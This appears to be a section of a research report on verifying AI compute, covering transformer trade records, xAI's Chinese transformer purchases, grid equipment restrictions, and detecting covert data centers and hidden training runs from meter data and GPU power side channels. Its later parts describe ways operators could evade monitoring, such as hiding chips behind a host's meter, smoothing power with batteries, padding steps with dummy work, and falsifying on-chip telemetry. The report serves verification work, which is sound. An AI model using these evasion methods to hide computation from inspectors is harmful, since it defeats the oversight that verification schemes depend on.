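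Spreading the chips out has drawbacks for the operator. Ordinary data centers use about 10 kilowatts per rack, compared with about 140 for a rack of 72 GPUs at Fairwater, so 10 megawatts of computing equipment would need about 1,000 ordinary racks instead of 71. Fewer chips could share the short copper links within a rack, so the cluster would need more optical transceivers and would run some large models less efficiently. The operator might also have to use older chips, since Nvidia designed its GB200 racks for liquid cooling.

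Even so, a ban that pushed operators toward air cooling could make their data centers harder to find. Dense racks need the large outdoor equipment that Epoch AI counts. The same chips spread over a bigger building could use more ordinary air conditioning, and the building might look like Amazon's standard data centers, which Epoch AI cannot yet measure with its cooling model.

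## Tracing transformers and substation equipment through trade records

The electricity that powers AI chips has to pass through transformers, and transformers shipped overseas leave trade records. In November 2025, the newsletter Oligarch Watch used such records to show that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), had bought Chinese transformers for its data centers in Memphis.

### What the customs records showed

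Oligarch Watch's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* draws on bills of lading, which shipping companies issue for their cargo. US customs releases data from the manifests of arriving ships, and firms such as Datamyne compile and sell it. From October 2024, CTC Property LLC received at least eight shipments of transformers from China, which together weighed 2,218 metric tons and came in 1,069 packages. All the transformers were three-phase and filled with mineral oil. Some could handle more than 10,000 kilovolt-amperes (kVA) and others between 650 and 10,000. In practice, a transformer can deliver slightly less than one kilowatt for each kVA of capacity.

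A search of the data for "xAI" would have missed these shipments. Property records link them to the company. In public notes on the Colossus supercomputer, Lockwood quotes a report that "CTC Properties", an xAI affiliate, bought several parcels of land in Memphis for almost $80 million.

The Daily Beast's *Musk's AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* adds that the shipments came from Shanghai. Shanghai is a port, so this does not identify the factory. xAI replied to The Daily Beast only with "Legacy Media Lies", without disputing any particular figure.

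The ratings are vague, probably because they come from customs classes rather than the transformers' nameplates. The international tariff code for liquid-filled transformers divides them at 650 and 10,000 kVA, the same numbers that appear in the report. National codes can use narrower ranges. Wove's *Hyundai Heavy Industries 8.5MVA Utility Step-Up Transformer from China*, a page from a tariff guide, gives a US code for units between 2,500 and 10,000 kVA. But a unit described only as "above 10,000" could be rated at 12,000 kVA or 400,000 kVA.

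The number of packages does not give the number of transformers either. The average package weighed about 2 tons, while a transformer above 10,000 kVA usually weighs more than 15 tons, so many packages must have held radiators, insulators and other parts that manufacturers ship separately.

The shipment records also do not show which building the equipment went to, or when xAI switched it on. Mabee's *Database of Chinese-Manufactured Transformers and Equipment in the U.S. Energy Sector* has the same problem with location. Its entries with no state are units that entered the country but whose final location is unknown.

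Other purchases can't be traced through this data. It covers only shipments by sea, so it omits equipment that arrives by truck or train from Mexico or Canada. Importers can also ask customs to keep their names confidential, and transformers made in American factories never pass through customs. xAI has publicized purchases from Hyosung HICO, a South Korean-owned manufacturer with a factory in Memphis, and *Elon Musk-founded xAI could purchase large order of transformers* (Surrett, 2025) reported on a possible large order in May 2025.

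Oligarch Watch also started with a famous company and a known data center, and it confirmed something about that site more than a year after the first shipment. Finding an unknown data center from the same records would be much harder.

### How much power the transformers could carry

The weight allows a rough estimate of the load. A transformer's weight grows more slowly than its capacity, approximately with the three-quarter power. Assume that a 2,500 kVA unit weighs 6.25 tons:

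*weight = 6.25 tons × (capacity ÷ 2,500 kVA)^0.75*

A 50,000 kVA unit would then weigh about 59 tons. It has 20 times the capacity of the small unit but only about nine times the weight.

The same electricity usually passes first through a large transformer at the substation and then through a small one near the computers, so adding up the capacities of all the transformers would overstate the load they can supply. The table assumes that xAI used the Chinese units for both steps, so the total capacity of the small ones limits the load. It also assumes that 95 percent of the apparent power does useful work, and that the operator runs the transformers at 50 or 75 percent of capacity to leave a reserve.

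| Share of weight in 2,500 kVA units (the rest in 50,000 kVA units) | Capacity of the small units | Load at 50 percent | Load at 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 887,000 kVA | 421 megawatts | 632 megawatts |
| Half | 444,000 kVA | 211 megawatts | 316 megawatts |
| A quarter | 222,000 kVA | 105 megawatts | 158 megawatts |

The first row is an extreme case because the shipments included some units above 10,000 kVA. But if xAI bought many of its small transformers elsewhere, the large Chinese ones could have served more than the table shows.

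According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 and the first cluster at Colossus 2 together had roughly 500 megawatts of computing equipment in late 2025. The Chinese transformers could have served between a fifth and nearly all of that equipment. This estimate is enough to show that the buyer was building something very large, but too imprecise to count its chips. It is also far below xAI's planned capacity. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) reports that a third building would raise the company's capacity in the area to almost 2 gigawatts.

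### Large transformers, small transformers and the rest of a substation

A transformer consists mainly of copper coils around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil magnetizes the core, which produces a voltage in the other coil. Voltage is proportional to the number of turns, so if the second coil has a tenth as many turns as the first, it delivers a tenth of the voltage.

PolicyRisk's *Large Power Transformers (LPTs) & Generator Step-Up Units* defines a large power transformer as a custom-built unit of at least 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or 100,000 kVA. Such a unit might lower the voltage from a 345-kilovolt line to 34.5 kilovolts. Much smaller distribution transformers then lower it to a few hundred volts. Manufacturers build these in long runs of similar models.

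A campus that draws 300 megawatts needs about 316 MVA of transformer capacity. It might have four large transformers of 150 MVA each, so that three could carry the load if one failed. It would also need about 170 distribution transformers of 2,500 kVA each, run at 75 percent of capacity. The four large units are harder to buy because each needs its own design and a place in a crowded factory schedule.

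A substation also needs breakers, switchgear and other equipment. The waiting times below are for US buyers, and those for breakers and switchgear are approximate.

| Equipment | Some main makers | Concentration | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | Siemens Energy, Hitachi Energy, Hyosung, HD Hyundai Electric, GE Vernova, TBEA | Moderate, with factories in Europe, Asia and North America | Two to five years |
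| Distribution transformers | Eaton, Hitachi Energy, Prolec GE, Howard Industries, many Chinese companies | Low | About a year and a half for the pad-mounted type |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, Mitsubishi Electric | Moderate, mostly in Europe, Japan, South Korea and China | Two to three years |
| Switchgear | Eaton, Schneider Electric, Siemens, ABB | Low | About a year or more |
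| Tap changers, which adjust the voltage by changing the number of turns in use | Reinhausen (Germany), Hitachi Energy, Huaming (China) | High | Part of the wait for the transformer |
| Electrical steel for the cores | Baowu (China), Nippon Steel, POSCO, Cleveland-Cliffs | Moderate; China is the largest producer, and Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US one | Part of the wait for the transformer |

Large transformers can be hard to get even when many companies make transformers. According to Liao's newsletter article *Why China Delivers Large Transformers for AIDC Faster Than the U.S*, Siemens Energy and Hitachi Energy are best placed in the market for large units, while Eaton is stronger in distribution equipment and switchgear and can't quickly move into large units.

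The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that waits for large transformers have doubled or tripled since 2019, to as long as four years, according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* cites the research firm Sightline Climate for waits of up to five years for large units, compared with 24 to 30 months before 2020. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* gave an average wait of about 75 weeks for pad-mounted distribution transformers, which stand on the ground in metal cabinets.

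The US shortage of power transformers may be easing. In August 2025, Wood Mackenzie put that year's shortfall at 30 percent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese suppliers set to gain from global AI boom despite trade tensions*. A year later, Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* put the 2026 shortfall at 15 percent.

Tap changers are the most concentrated item in the table, so a register of their sales might be a cheap way to count large transformers. However, it would cover the whole electricity industry, and most distribution transformers have no tap changer that works under load.

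Electrical steel is also scarce, which S&P Global (2025) blames for part of the transformer shortage. Companies could easily avoid a restriction on the steel by trading a more finished product. Manufacturers facing US tariffs have increasingly imported complete cores from Canada and Mexico, and the monthly value of these imports rose from $10 million in 2018 to more than $40 million in 2025, according to EE Power's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*.

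### American dependence on Chinese equipment

US imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 units in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. These widely repeated figures come from Wood Mackenzie. Bloomberg reported them, and Tom's Hardware took them from Bloomberg.

Most of the 8,000 can't have been large power transformers. If each had a capacity of 100 MVA, together they could carry about 800 gigawatts, roughly the peak electricity demand of the United States. "High-power" must therefore include much smaller units, like many of those xAI bought.

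Other figures make the dependence look smaller. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, an article from the pro-tariff Coalition for Prosperous America, reports that China's direct share of US transformer imports fell from 27 percent to 10 percent. Both trends are possible at once because total imports have grown quickly and a unit count weights small and large transformers equally. Bloomberg also reported that China's share was still near 30 percent in certain categories of transformers and switchgear.

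Canada, Mexico and South Korea are the largest suppliers of high-power transformers for American data centers, according to Tom's Hardware. In Transformers Magazine's *US Faces 30 % transformer shortfall in 2025*, Wood Mackenzie analyst Ben Boucher expected imports to make up about 80 percent of the US supply of power transformers and 50 percent of the supply of distribution transformers in 2025.

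Chinese manufacturers matter most to buyers who need transformers quickly. Tom's Hardware notes that AI companies want to build a data center in under 18 months, which is impossible if the transformer takes four years. Boucher told Latitude Media in *Three questions left open by Trump's bulk power executive order* that imports of large power transformers from China had quadrupled since 2023, in line with demand from data centers.

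The shortage gives some idea of what a deliberate denial might achieve. Bloomberg reported that close to half of the US data centers planned for 2026 would probably be delayed or canceled, and gave the short supply of transformers, switchgear and batteries as a major reason. About 12 gigawatts of capacity was due to open that year, but only a third of it was under construction. Local opposition and other problems also stop projects, so equipment does not explain the whole gap. Companies willing to buy from China, as xAI was, could avoid much of the wait.

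### The US restrictions of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration first tried to keep Chinese equipment out of data centers abroad. Under its AI diffusion framework, a set of export rules for AI chips, cloud companies that wanted a special license had to submit plans for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centers and supply chains, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025.

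President Trump issued a much broader order on August 26, 2026. It is numbered 14421 in the Federal Register's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), though Wood Mackenzie's early analysis has 14420. The order prohibits buying, importing, transferring or installing certain foreign-made equipment for the bulk-power system, meaning power plants and the high-voltage network. The equipment covered includes substation transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers, voltage regulators, meters and backup generators.

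The ban applies to a Chinese transformer only after the energy secretary determines that the transaction involves a "covered foreign entity" and creates an undue or unacceptable risk. Countries under a US arms embargo are covered, and the secretary can add others. Boucher expects 99.9 percent of the affected imports, by value, to be Chinese. The secretary can also order owners to disconnect or remove installed equipment, after considering whether secure replacements are available.

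The order's two reasons are that foreign equipment might contain digital backdoors and that a trade dispute might cut off the supply. Evidence for the first is mixed. US authorities seized a Chinese transformer bound for a Colorado substation in 2019, but their reasons remain classified. *US grid equipment ban a 'political show,' contradicts real industrial needs* (Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters, reports that the Department of Energy analyzed about 30 Chinese-made inverters in January 2026 and found no sign of malicious communication equipment. Inverters contain far more electronics than transformers, which are mostly steel, copper and oil. The second reason, dependence on a rival for scarce equipment, is easier to support.

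It is unclear whether the order applies to data centers. It covers transmission lines of 69 kilovolts or more but excludes local distribution. Boucher initially thought it would stop at the substation transformer. On that reading, it could have covered some of xAI's units above 10,000 kVA, depending on where xAI installed them, but not the small ones near the computers. It is also unclear how the rules will treat Chinese companies' factories in other countries.

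The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) expects the final rules around December 24, 2026. They may be weak. A similar order in May 2020 was unclear about what it prohibited and never took full effect, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*. Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, reports that companies in the industry welcomed the new order's aim but objected to restrictions based on geography rather than on what the equipment can do.

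The order also requires the energy secretary to recommend ways to identify and inventory risky equipment, which could matter more for counting AI compute than the ban. If the inventory included transformers at private substations, it would link units to addresses, which customs data does not do. Applications for exceptions could also show the government the buyer, capacity and location before the equipment arrived. Counting compute is not the order's purpose, though, and officials concerned about sabotage may not share the records with officials who track AI chips.

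### Why the United States could not deny transformers to China

China makes about 60 percent of the world's transformers, according to *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (Pan, 2026). Its transformer exports rose 36 percent in 2025 to a record 64.6 billion yuan ($8.9 billion). The industry has around 3,000 companies, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

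PolicyRisk lists China as supplying only 10 percent of large power transformers, behind South Korea, Germany, the United States, Mexico and India, but gives no source for these shares. They look more like shares of the American market than of the world market, since China's own grid uses many large units from Chinese factories.

A US export ban would therefore have almost no effect on Chinese data centers. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI industry in 2025 and told Fortune (2025) that people there consider power for data centers a "solved problem". She said she was not an energy expert, but the export figures support the claim at least for equipment, since a country short of transformers would have trouble exporting so many.

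Specialized parts might offer a little more leverage. Germany's Reinhausen is a leading maker of tap changers for the highest voltages. Liao's newsletter article *Inside China's Transformer Export Boom* lists gaps in high-end technology among the Chinese industry's weaknesses. But Huaming and other Chinese companies also make tap changers, and a data center can connect at a voltage where Chinese parts are well established.

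China is in a better position to deny transformers to the United States. A sudden stop in exports would hit the data centers that turned to Chinese suppliers because all the others had waiting lists. Washington has to consider this when it restricts HBM or AI chips, because Beijing could retaliate by cutting off equipment that American AI companies need.

Some equipment would get around such a ban, as minerals did after Beijing banned exports of antimony and some other minerals to the United States in December 2024. From December to April, the United States imported 3,834 metric tons of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, more than in almost the previous three years combined, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How US buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025). A 100-ton transformer with a serial number and a custom design is harder to disguise than powder, but small distribution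 units would be easier to send through a third country, especially if a local company did the final assembly.

The United States and its allies could refuse to supply a third country, but Chinese manufacturers would gladly take the orders. Even if the United States and China agreed on a ban, they would need South Korea, Germany, India and several other countries to cooperate.

### Doing without new transformers

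A buyer who can't get a large transformer can often use several smaller ones. By the formula above, one 100 MVA unit weighs about 99 tons, and ten 10 MVA units weigh about 177. The smaller units therefore need nearly 80 percent more material, as well as more land and more breakers. The buyer also needs a connection at a lower voltage, since manufacturers rarely build 10 MVA units for 345-kilovolt lines. An AI company could easily afford all this, because electrical equipment makes up less than 10 percent of a data center's total cost, according to Tom's Hardware. A control on units above 100 MVA would mostly lead buyers to order smaller ones.

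Dealers also sell refurbished transformers. Used distribution units are easy to fit into a new site because their voltages are standard, but large transformers are harder to place because each was ordered for a particular substation. Either kind can be sold within a country without appearing in any trade record.

An operator may not need to buy a transformer if it takes over a site that already has a substation. Smelters, closed factories and cryptocurrency mines can have large grid connections. Core Scientific, a US bitcoin mining company, has converted several of its mines into data centers for CoreWeave. The transformers at such a site may be years old, so recent orders would not show that AI chips had replaced the mining machines.

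But a factory's old connection may be too small. According to measuredai in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, xAI filled a closed Electrolux appliance factory with 100,000 H100s in 122 days. By the usual rule of thumb, that many H100s need about 100 megawatts, far more than an appliance factory uses. xAI made up the difference with gas turbines. In a letter to Musk, the US congressman Frank Pallone (2026) wrote that at least 16 turbines, with a capacity of 105 megawatts, were at the site by June 12, 2024. xAI also paid for a new grid connection, spending $35 million on one substation and committing $20 million to another, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis*.

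A data center with on-site turbines can do without the large transformer but still needs the small ones. Many generators of this size produce electricity at about 13.8 kilovolts, and the operator can send it straight to distribution transformers beside the data halls. The operator then doesn't need a high-voltage line or have to wait for a 100 MVA transformer.

Gas turbines are also backlogged. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova expected to end 2025 with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reserved production slots, which is four years of work at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in 2026.

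Smaller machines are easier to get. Caterpillar's Solar Turbines, Baker Hughes and others make turbines for pipelines and factories, and an operator can also use piston engines or fuel cells. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company* reports that Musk acquired APR Energy, which owns gas and diesel turbines with a total capacity of more than 1 gigawatt. The turbines are mounted on trailers, so they can be moved to a new site by road. Together they could power roughly a million H100-equivalents, not counting cooling.

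Large turbines meet the test of supplier concentration better than transformers do, and their makers know where most of them are because they usually service them for decades. A reporting rule for three companies would be fairly simple, but it would miss the smaller machines that xAI used. China could withstand an export ban, since it gets most of its electricity from coal, hydropower, wind and solar power and builds some gas turbines itself.

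Turbines also leave other traces. They need a gas pipeline or frequent fuel deliveries, and their hot exhaust shows up in thermal images. Most countries also require permits for them, but a permit file exists only if the operator applies. Pallone wrote that many of the turbines at xAI's sites started running without air permits, so a search of permit files alone would have missed them.

### Picking out data centers among other buyers

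Utilities and factories buy most transformers, and a hidden data center's purchases could easily go unnoticed among theirs. China exported about 315,000 transformers in 2025, estimated from the average price of 205,000 yuan that Pan gives. A data center that draws 10 megawatts in total needs only six 2,500 kVA distribution transformers, which could just as well be for a hospital or a food factory, plus perhaps one larger unit at the substation.

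Large orders are easier to notice because few buyers other than utilities and heavy industry need several 100 MVA transformers, and utilities usually plan such purchases years ahead. A newly formed property company that wants them within a year, for a plot beside a high-voltage line, deserves a closer look. CTC Property would have fit that description if its largest transformers were that big.

In the United States, the manufacturer's nationality is another clue. Wood Mackenzie found that American utilities had largely avoided Chinese suppliers since the 2020 order, while data centers bought from them to get equipment sooner, particularly units of 100 MVA and above. An American company other than a utility that imports such a unit from China is therefore quite likely to be building a data center. This clue will lose its value if the new order stops these imports, and it does not work in countries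 where utilities routinely buy Chinese equipment.

As an invented example, suppose buyers in one country order 2,000 transformers above 10 MVA in a year, 100 of them for data centers. A filter based on size, speed and location catches 80 percent of the data center orders and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. That leaves 175 orders to investigate, 80 for data centers and 95 for other uses. Analysts could check 175 addresses in satellite images, or ask the utilities whose meters record each site's demand. They could not do the same for hundreds of thousands of distribution transformers.

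C4ADS (2026), a US research group that investigates illicit trade, has already traced smuggled AI chips by combining Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data. Transformers are much heavier than chips and harder to hide, but exporting them is normally legal, so sellers do not have to ask who will use them.

The filter would work best on private companies that import their equipment and have no reason to hide. A government that wanted to conceal a data center could have its national utility order the transformers along with thousands of others. China could buy them from domestic manufacturers, so inspectors there would have to see those manufacturers' sales records. Even then, a hidden 10-megawatt site would account for only a handful of ordinary units.

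## Reading electricity use as a sign of computing

A transformer leaves a trade record only when someone ships it, but a data center uses electricity for as long as its chips run. A regulator could look for undeclared data centers by searching electricity records for large loads that hardly change between day and night. At a declared site, inspectors could use more frequent measurements of power use to check whether the chips are training a model or answering users.

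### How many sites have similar loads

In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts. They estimated that 335 to 1,325 of these were above 10 megawatts, including 110 to 225 above 100 megawatts. These ranges are 70 percent confidence intervals. The count above 10 megawatts was probably too low because the data omitted many Chinese sites and companies' own data centers.

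The estimates also predate most of the AI building boom. A typical new data center then had a capacity of about 20 megawatts, while the 96 sites in Epoch AI's census average 157 megawatts for computing equipment alone. The census mainly covers the largest sites, so it can't be used to update the older estimates for small ones.

Many ordinary buildings use as much power as a small data center. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that 16 H100s draw about 16 kilowatts in practice, or 26 with cooling. A 2018 US government survey implies that about 943,000 commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, and about 8,000 average more than 1 megawatt. Homes are easier to rule out, because the average American household uses only 1.2 kilowatts.

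### Inspections per hidden site

Data centers draw power at a nearly constant rate, which narrows the search for them. Load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, is typically about 0.5 for a business that closes at night and close to 1 for chips that train around the clock. Parshall examined 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts and found that only 6, or 0.8 percent, had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. About 4 percent exceeded 0.9 in at least one month.

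These shares can serve as false-alarm rates:

*false alarms = ordinary buildings × false-alarm rate*

The table applies both rates to US commercial buildings of different sizes, although Parshall measured them only for buildings above 50 kilowatts.

| Average load | Ordinary buildings | False alarms at 0.8 percent | False alarms at 4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 25 kilowatts | 943,000 | 7,500 | 38,000 |
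| Above 50 kilowatts | 492,000 | 3,900 | 20,000 |
| Above 1 megawatt | 8,000 | 64 | 320 |

Suppose a country has one hidden site of 26 kilowatts with its own meter, and the stricter test flags it. Inspectors visiting the flagged buildings in random order would need an average of about 3,800 visits to find it, and could need up to 7,500. With 13 such sites, visiting every flagged building would take about 580 inspections per site found.

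The true false-alarm rate could be much lower. In a model of the whole US building stock, fewer than 10 of the 492,000 buildings above 50 kilowatts passed the stricter test. The 796 measured buildings were mostly at universities and public institutions, so they may not be typical. But the table leaves out factories, some of which, such as smelters and paper mills, run day and night.

**Hiding behind a larger customer.** An evader could avoid the load factor test by putting the chips behind the meter of a hospital or factory. Parshall assumes that the chips would go unnoticed if the host used at least five times as much power as they did. About 235,000 US sites are large enough to hide 16 H100s. If meter data can't distinguish between them, inspectors have to choose at random. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden site, they need

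*inspections = possible hosts × (1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ hidden sites))*

The table spreads these inspections over two years, the longest that Parshall expects a covert training run to last.

| Operations used in training | Sites with 16 H100s each | Inspections a year | Sites with 2,048 H100s each | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 1 | 329 |
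| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 12 | 77 |

Larger training runs are easier to find because they need more hosts. Parshall considers the task manageable because the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

The inspection workload looks much less manageable at the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. In Rahman's simulator, which Parshall also uses, a run of 10²⁴ operations needs only two sites. By the formula above, finding one of them would take about 91,000 inspections a year. The table also assumes that inspectors know the size of the hidden sites and never overlook one they visit. If they overlooked half, the 13-site run would require 48,000 inspections a year.

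Parshall also assumes that a screen of meter data catches every site that uses more than a fifth of its host's power, but a simple screen for lasting increases in monthly consumption missed 17 to 26 percent of such sites. Adding the missed sites to the pool of possible hosts would roughly double the number of random inspections.

### Cryptocurrency mines as a precedent

Cryptocurrency mines also fill buildings with processors that run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mining sites in the United States with an estimated capacity of 10,275 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Some have capacities of up to 500 megawatts. This shows that a government can compile a useful list of large computing sites, but legal businesses have less reason to hide than the operator of a data center that violates a treaty.

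Utilities have found smaller and more secretive sites. Parshall describes how the utility in Chelan County, Washington, searched for unauthorized mines partly by looking for unusually large and lasting rises in consumption. By March 2018 it had identified 28 of them, and 19 had closed. In Dagestan, in Russia, engineers cut off the internet in two villages without warning and saw demand fall by 3.2 megawatts, which they attributed to about 900 mining machines. That test would work less well on distributed training, because a site can keep computing for some time without exchanging data with the others.

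The Canadian utility BC Hydro has dealt with loads of about the size relevant here. By the early 2010s, indoor cannabis farms in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, and the lights at a typical farm used 20 to 32 kilowatts. BC Hydro says it reduced the theft by more than 80 percent, initially with smart meters and analysis of transformer data. It later added an energy balance, which subtracts customers' metered consumption from the power entering a line; any unexplained difference may be theft. But a hidden data center would leave no such difference if its operator or host paid for the electricity.

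China's experience suggests that some operators will escape detection. Provinces began closing bitcoin mines in 2021, and data from the University of Cambridge showed almost no mining in the country that August. In September, China's share of the world's bitcoin computing power was back at 22 percent, which Cambridge interpreted as significant underground mining. Beijing ordered officials that month to look for abnormal electricity use. Jiangsu province found 4,502 internet addresses used for mining, but through network traffic rather than electricity use.

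Most of the cases Parshall collected involved stolen power or businesses paying household rates, so the utilities had their own reasons to investigate. They have no such reason to investigate a commercial customer who pays in full, so a regulator would have to require them to do it.

### How training differs from inference

Chips that train a model together calculate at high power, then exchange and apply updates at lower power. They do this in sync, so the power use of the whole cluster rises and falls with each training step. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured the power use of 16 H100s fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights. In each step of about 10 seconds, the GPUs drew roughly 11 kilowatts for a little over half the time and 8.6 kilowatts for the rest.

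The optimizer update, in which the chips change the model's weights, may be the clearest sign of training. Power drops briefly during the update because it depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Inference has no such update. It uses more power while processing a prompt than while writing the answer, but a busy server handles many requests at different stages, so its total power use has no steady rhythm. An idle GPU draws little current.

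Four studies from 2026 tested how well these differences identify the work:

- **Current to one GPU.** Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not encountered before.
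- **Sensors on the chip.** Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that GPUs already report, including power, temperature and memory use. With 93 training, 40 inference and 19 other workloads on nine types of GPU, they reached 98 percent accuracy.
- **Continuous monitoring of one GPU.** Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current on an H200. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within 3 seconds.
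- **Power of a whole data center.** Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

Readings from sensors on the chip are the least trustworthy, because they pass through software that the operator controls and could falsify, whereas inspectors can own and guard an external probe. Disguises also reduced the accuracy of the first two methods. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43 percent against the hardest disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp's fell to between 48 and 88 percent, but adding a check for the brief drop in power during the optimizer update raised it to at least 98 percent. The disguises they tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

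**Comparing power with declared work.** Inspectors using Kimpson's monitor record a GPU's power use during the operator's declared work, and the monitor raises an alarm when later power use looks different. It therefore needs no examples of training, but the recordings must cover everything the operator declares. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for almost all of the GPU's idle time. Including training in the recordings was more dangerous, because the monitor then missed hidden training without raising extra alarms. Inspectors therefore need to supervise the recordings and later test the monitor with known training.

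The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was busy for only about half an hour of that time, which is too short to rule out several false alarms an hour during inference. Kimpson also used one small model, with 168 million weights, on one GPU. A commercial service runs many larger models with changing demand, and each model might need its own recordings.

The simulated data center has a different weakness. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that training steps take about 0.7 to 2 seconds and searched for rhythms in a range around those values. Steps in three recorded training jobs that Parshall studied took 10 to 16 seconds, which is outside that range. To detect such jobs, inspectors would have to search a wider range, and might then mistake ordinary equipment for training more often. Even the reported 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about three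 false alarms a day if inspectors tested every five-minute period separately.

**How much work the power allows.** Electricity readings are less informative about the amount of computing than about its type. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, none of which an outside meter can measure. Suppose an operator declares a job that could plausibly use 60 to 100 kilowatt-hours, depending on how efficiently the chips run it. The operator could do the job with 60 and use the other 40 for hidden work.

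In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured these variations on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, measuring total energy use could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule with the same total energy as honest work could hide at least 41 percent.

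Rerunning the declared work under the observed conditions, along with other restrictions, lowered the limit to 5.9 percent. If the same percentage applied to a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors still could not rule out hidden work equal to the output of about 5,900 H100s. Power measurements are therefore more useful alongside the traffic recorders and rerun workloads proposed for declared data centers.

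### Where to put the meter

A meter close to the chips gives more detail but requires more cooperation from the operator. A "small site" in the table has 16 H100s.

| Measuring point | What it can show | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission substation | Sites of many megawatts; a small site is about 0.1 percent of the load on a 115-kilovolt line | Grid operator |
| Local power line | A small site switching on, if other demand is steady | Utility |
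| Building's main supply | Average load and load factor; training rhythms with faster readings | Utility or building owner |
| Rack | Similar rhythms, with less interference from other equipment | Data center operator |
| Single GPU | Type of work, within seconds | Data center operator, with constant protection of the probe |

A local line in the United States typically carries about 6 megawatts over three wires. A small hidden site drawing 26 kilowatts would add about 1 percent to the peak load of one wire. Parshall tested how visible such a site would be, using data from a substation meter on the Caltech campus, where total demand was about 1 megawatt. During the day, ordinary equipment caused jumps of 30 to 53 kilowatts, larger than the site's entire load. At night, the jump from the site switching on would have been about seven times the typical variation.

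Parshall also added recorded training jobs to measurements from the campus. A detector found the training rhythm in almost every hour when the chips drew power from only one of the three wires, even at a meter carrying several megawatts, but it usually missed the rhythm when they drew evenly from all three. A nationwide search would also produce too many false alarms, since one a day on each of the country's 200,000 local lines would add up to 6 million a month.

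Utilities already have enough data for the simpler tests. About 85 percent of US commercial meters are smart meters, which can record consumption every 15 minutes or every hour. These readings are frequent enough to calculate the load factor but far too infrequent to show training steps. The method for whole data centers needs at least two readings a second.

**Legal access.** Parshall notes that American law gives commercial customers less protection from searches than households, and that regulators can obtain administrative warrants. Using household data is more contentious. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used a lot of electricity to help them find cannabis growers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued over the practice.

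Access to power data is even harder to get between rival countries. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation, and a government hiding a data center could order its utility to falsify the records. Satellite images can be taken without that cooperation. Parshall's estimates apply to a country searching its own territory with meter data it trusts.

### What weakens the signal

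**Batteries and power smoothing.** A battery or capacitor can absorb power during the quiet part of each training step and release it during the busy part. This hides the rhythm of training but not the site's average load. The recorded job on 16 H100s would need only about 5 kilojoules of storage per step, a small fraction of what one commercial capacitor module holds. Nvidia's GB200 generation also has built-in power smoothing. Large swings in demand can disturb the grid, so operators have legitimate reasons to smooth their power use, and doing so is not evidence of cheating.

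An operator can try to disguise training by keeping GPUs busy with meaningless calculations during its quiet phases. Parshall estimates that this would raise the site's electricity use by about 4 percent for the recorded job. Varying the amount of work in each training step is more effective. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the strongest form of this hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute samples. Their method still detected at least 87 percent of these runs over a full day, and small experiments suggested that training this way would need 93 to 267 percent more computing to produce an equally good model.

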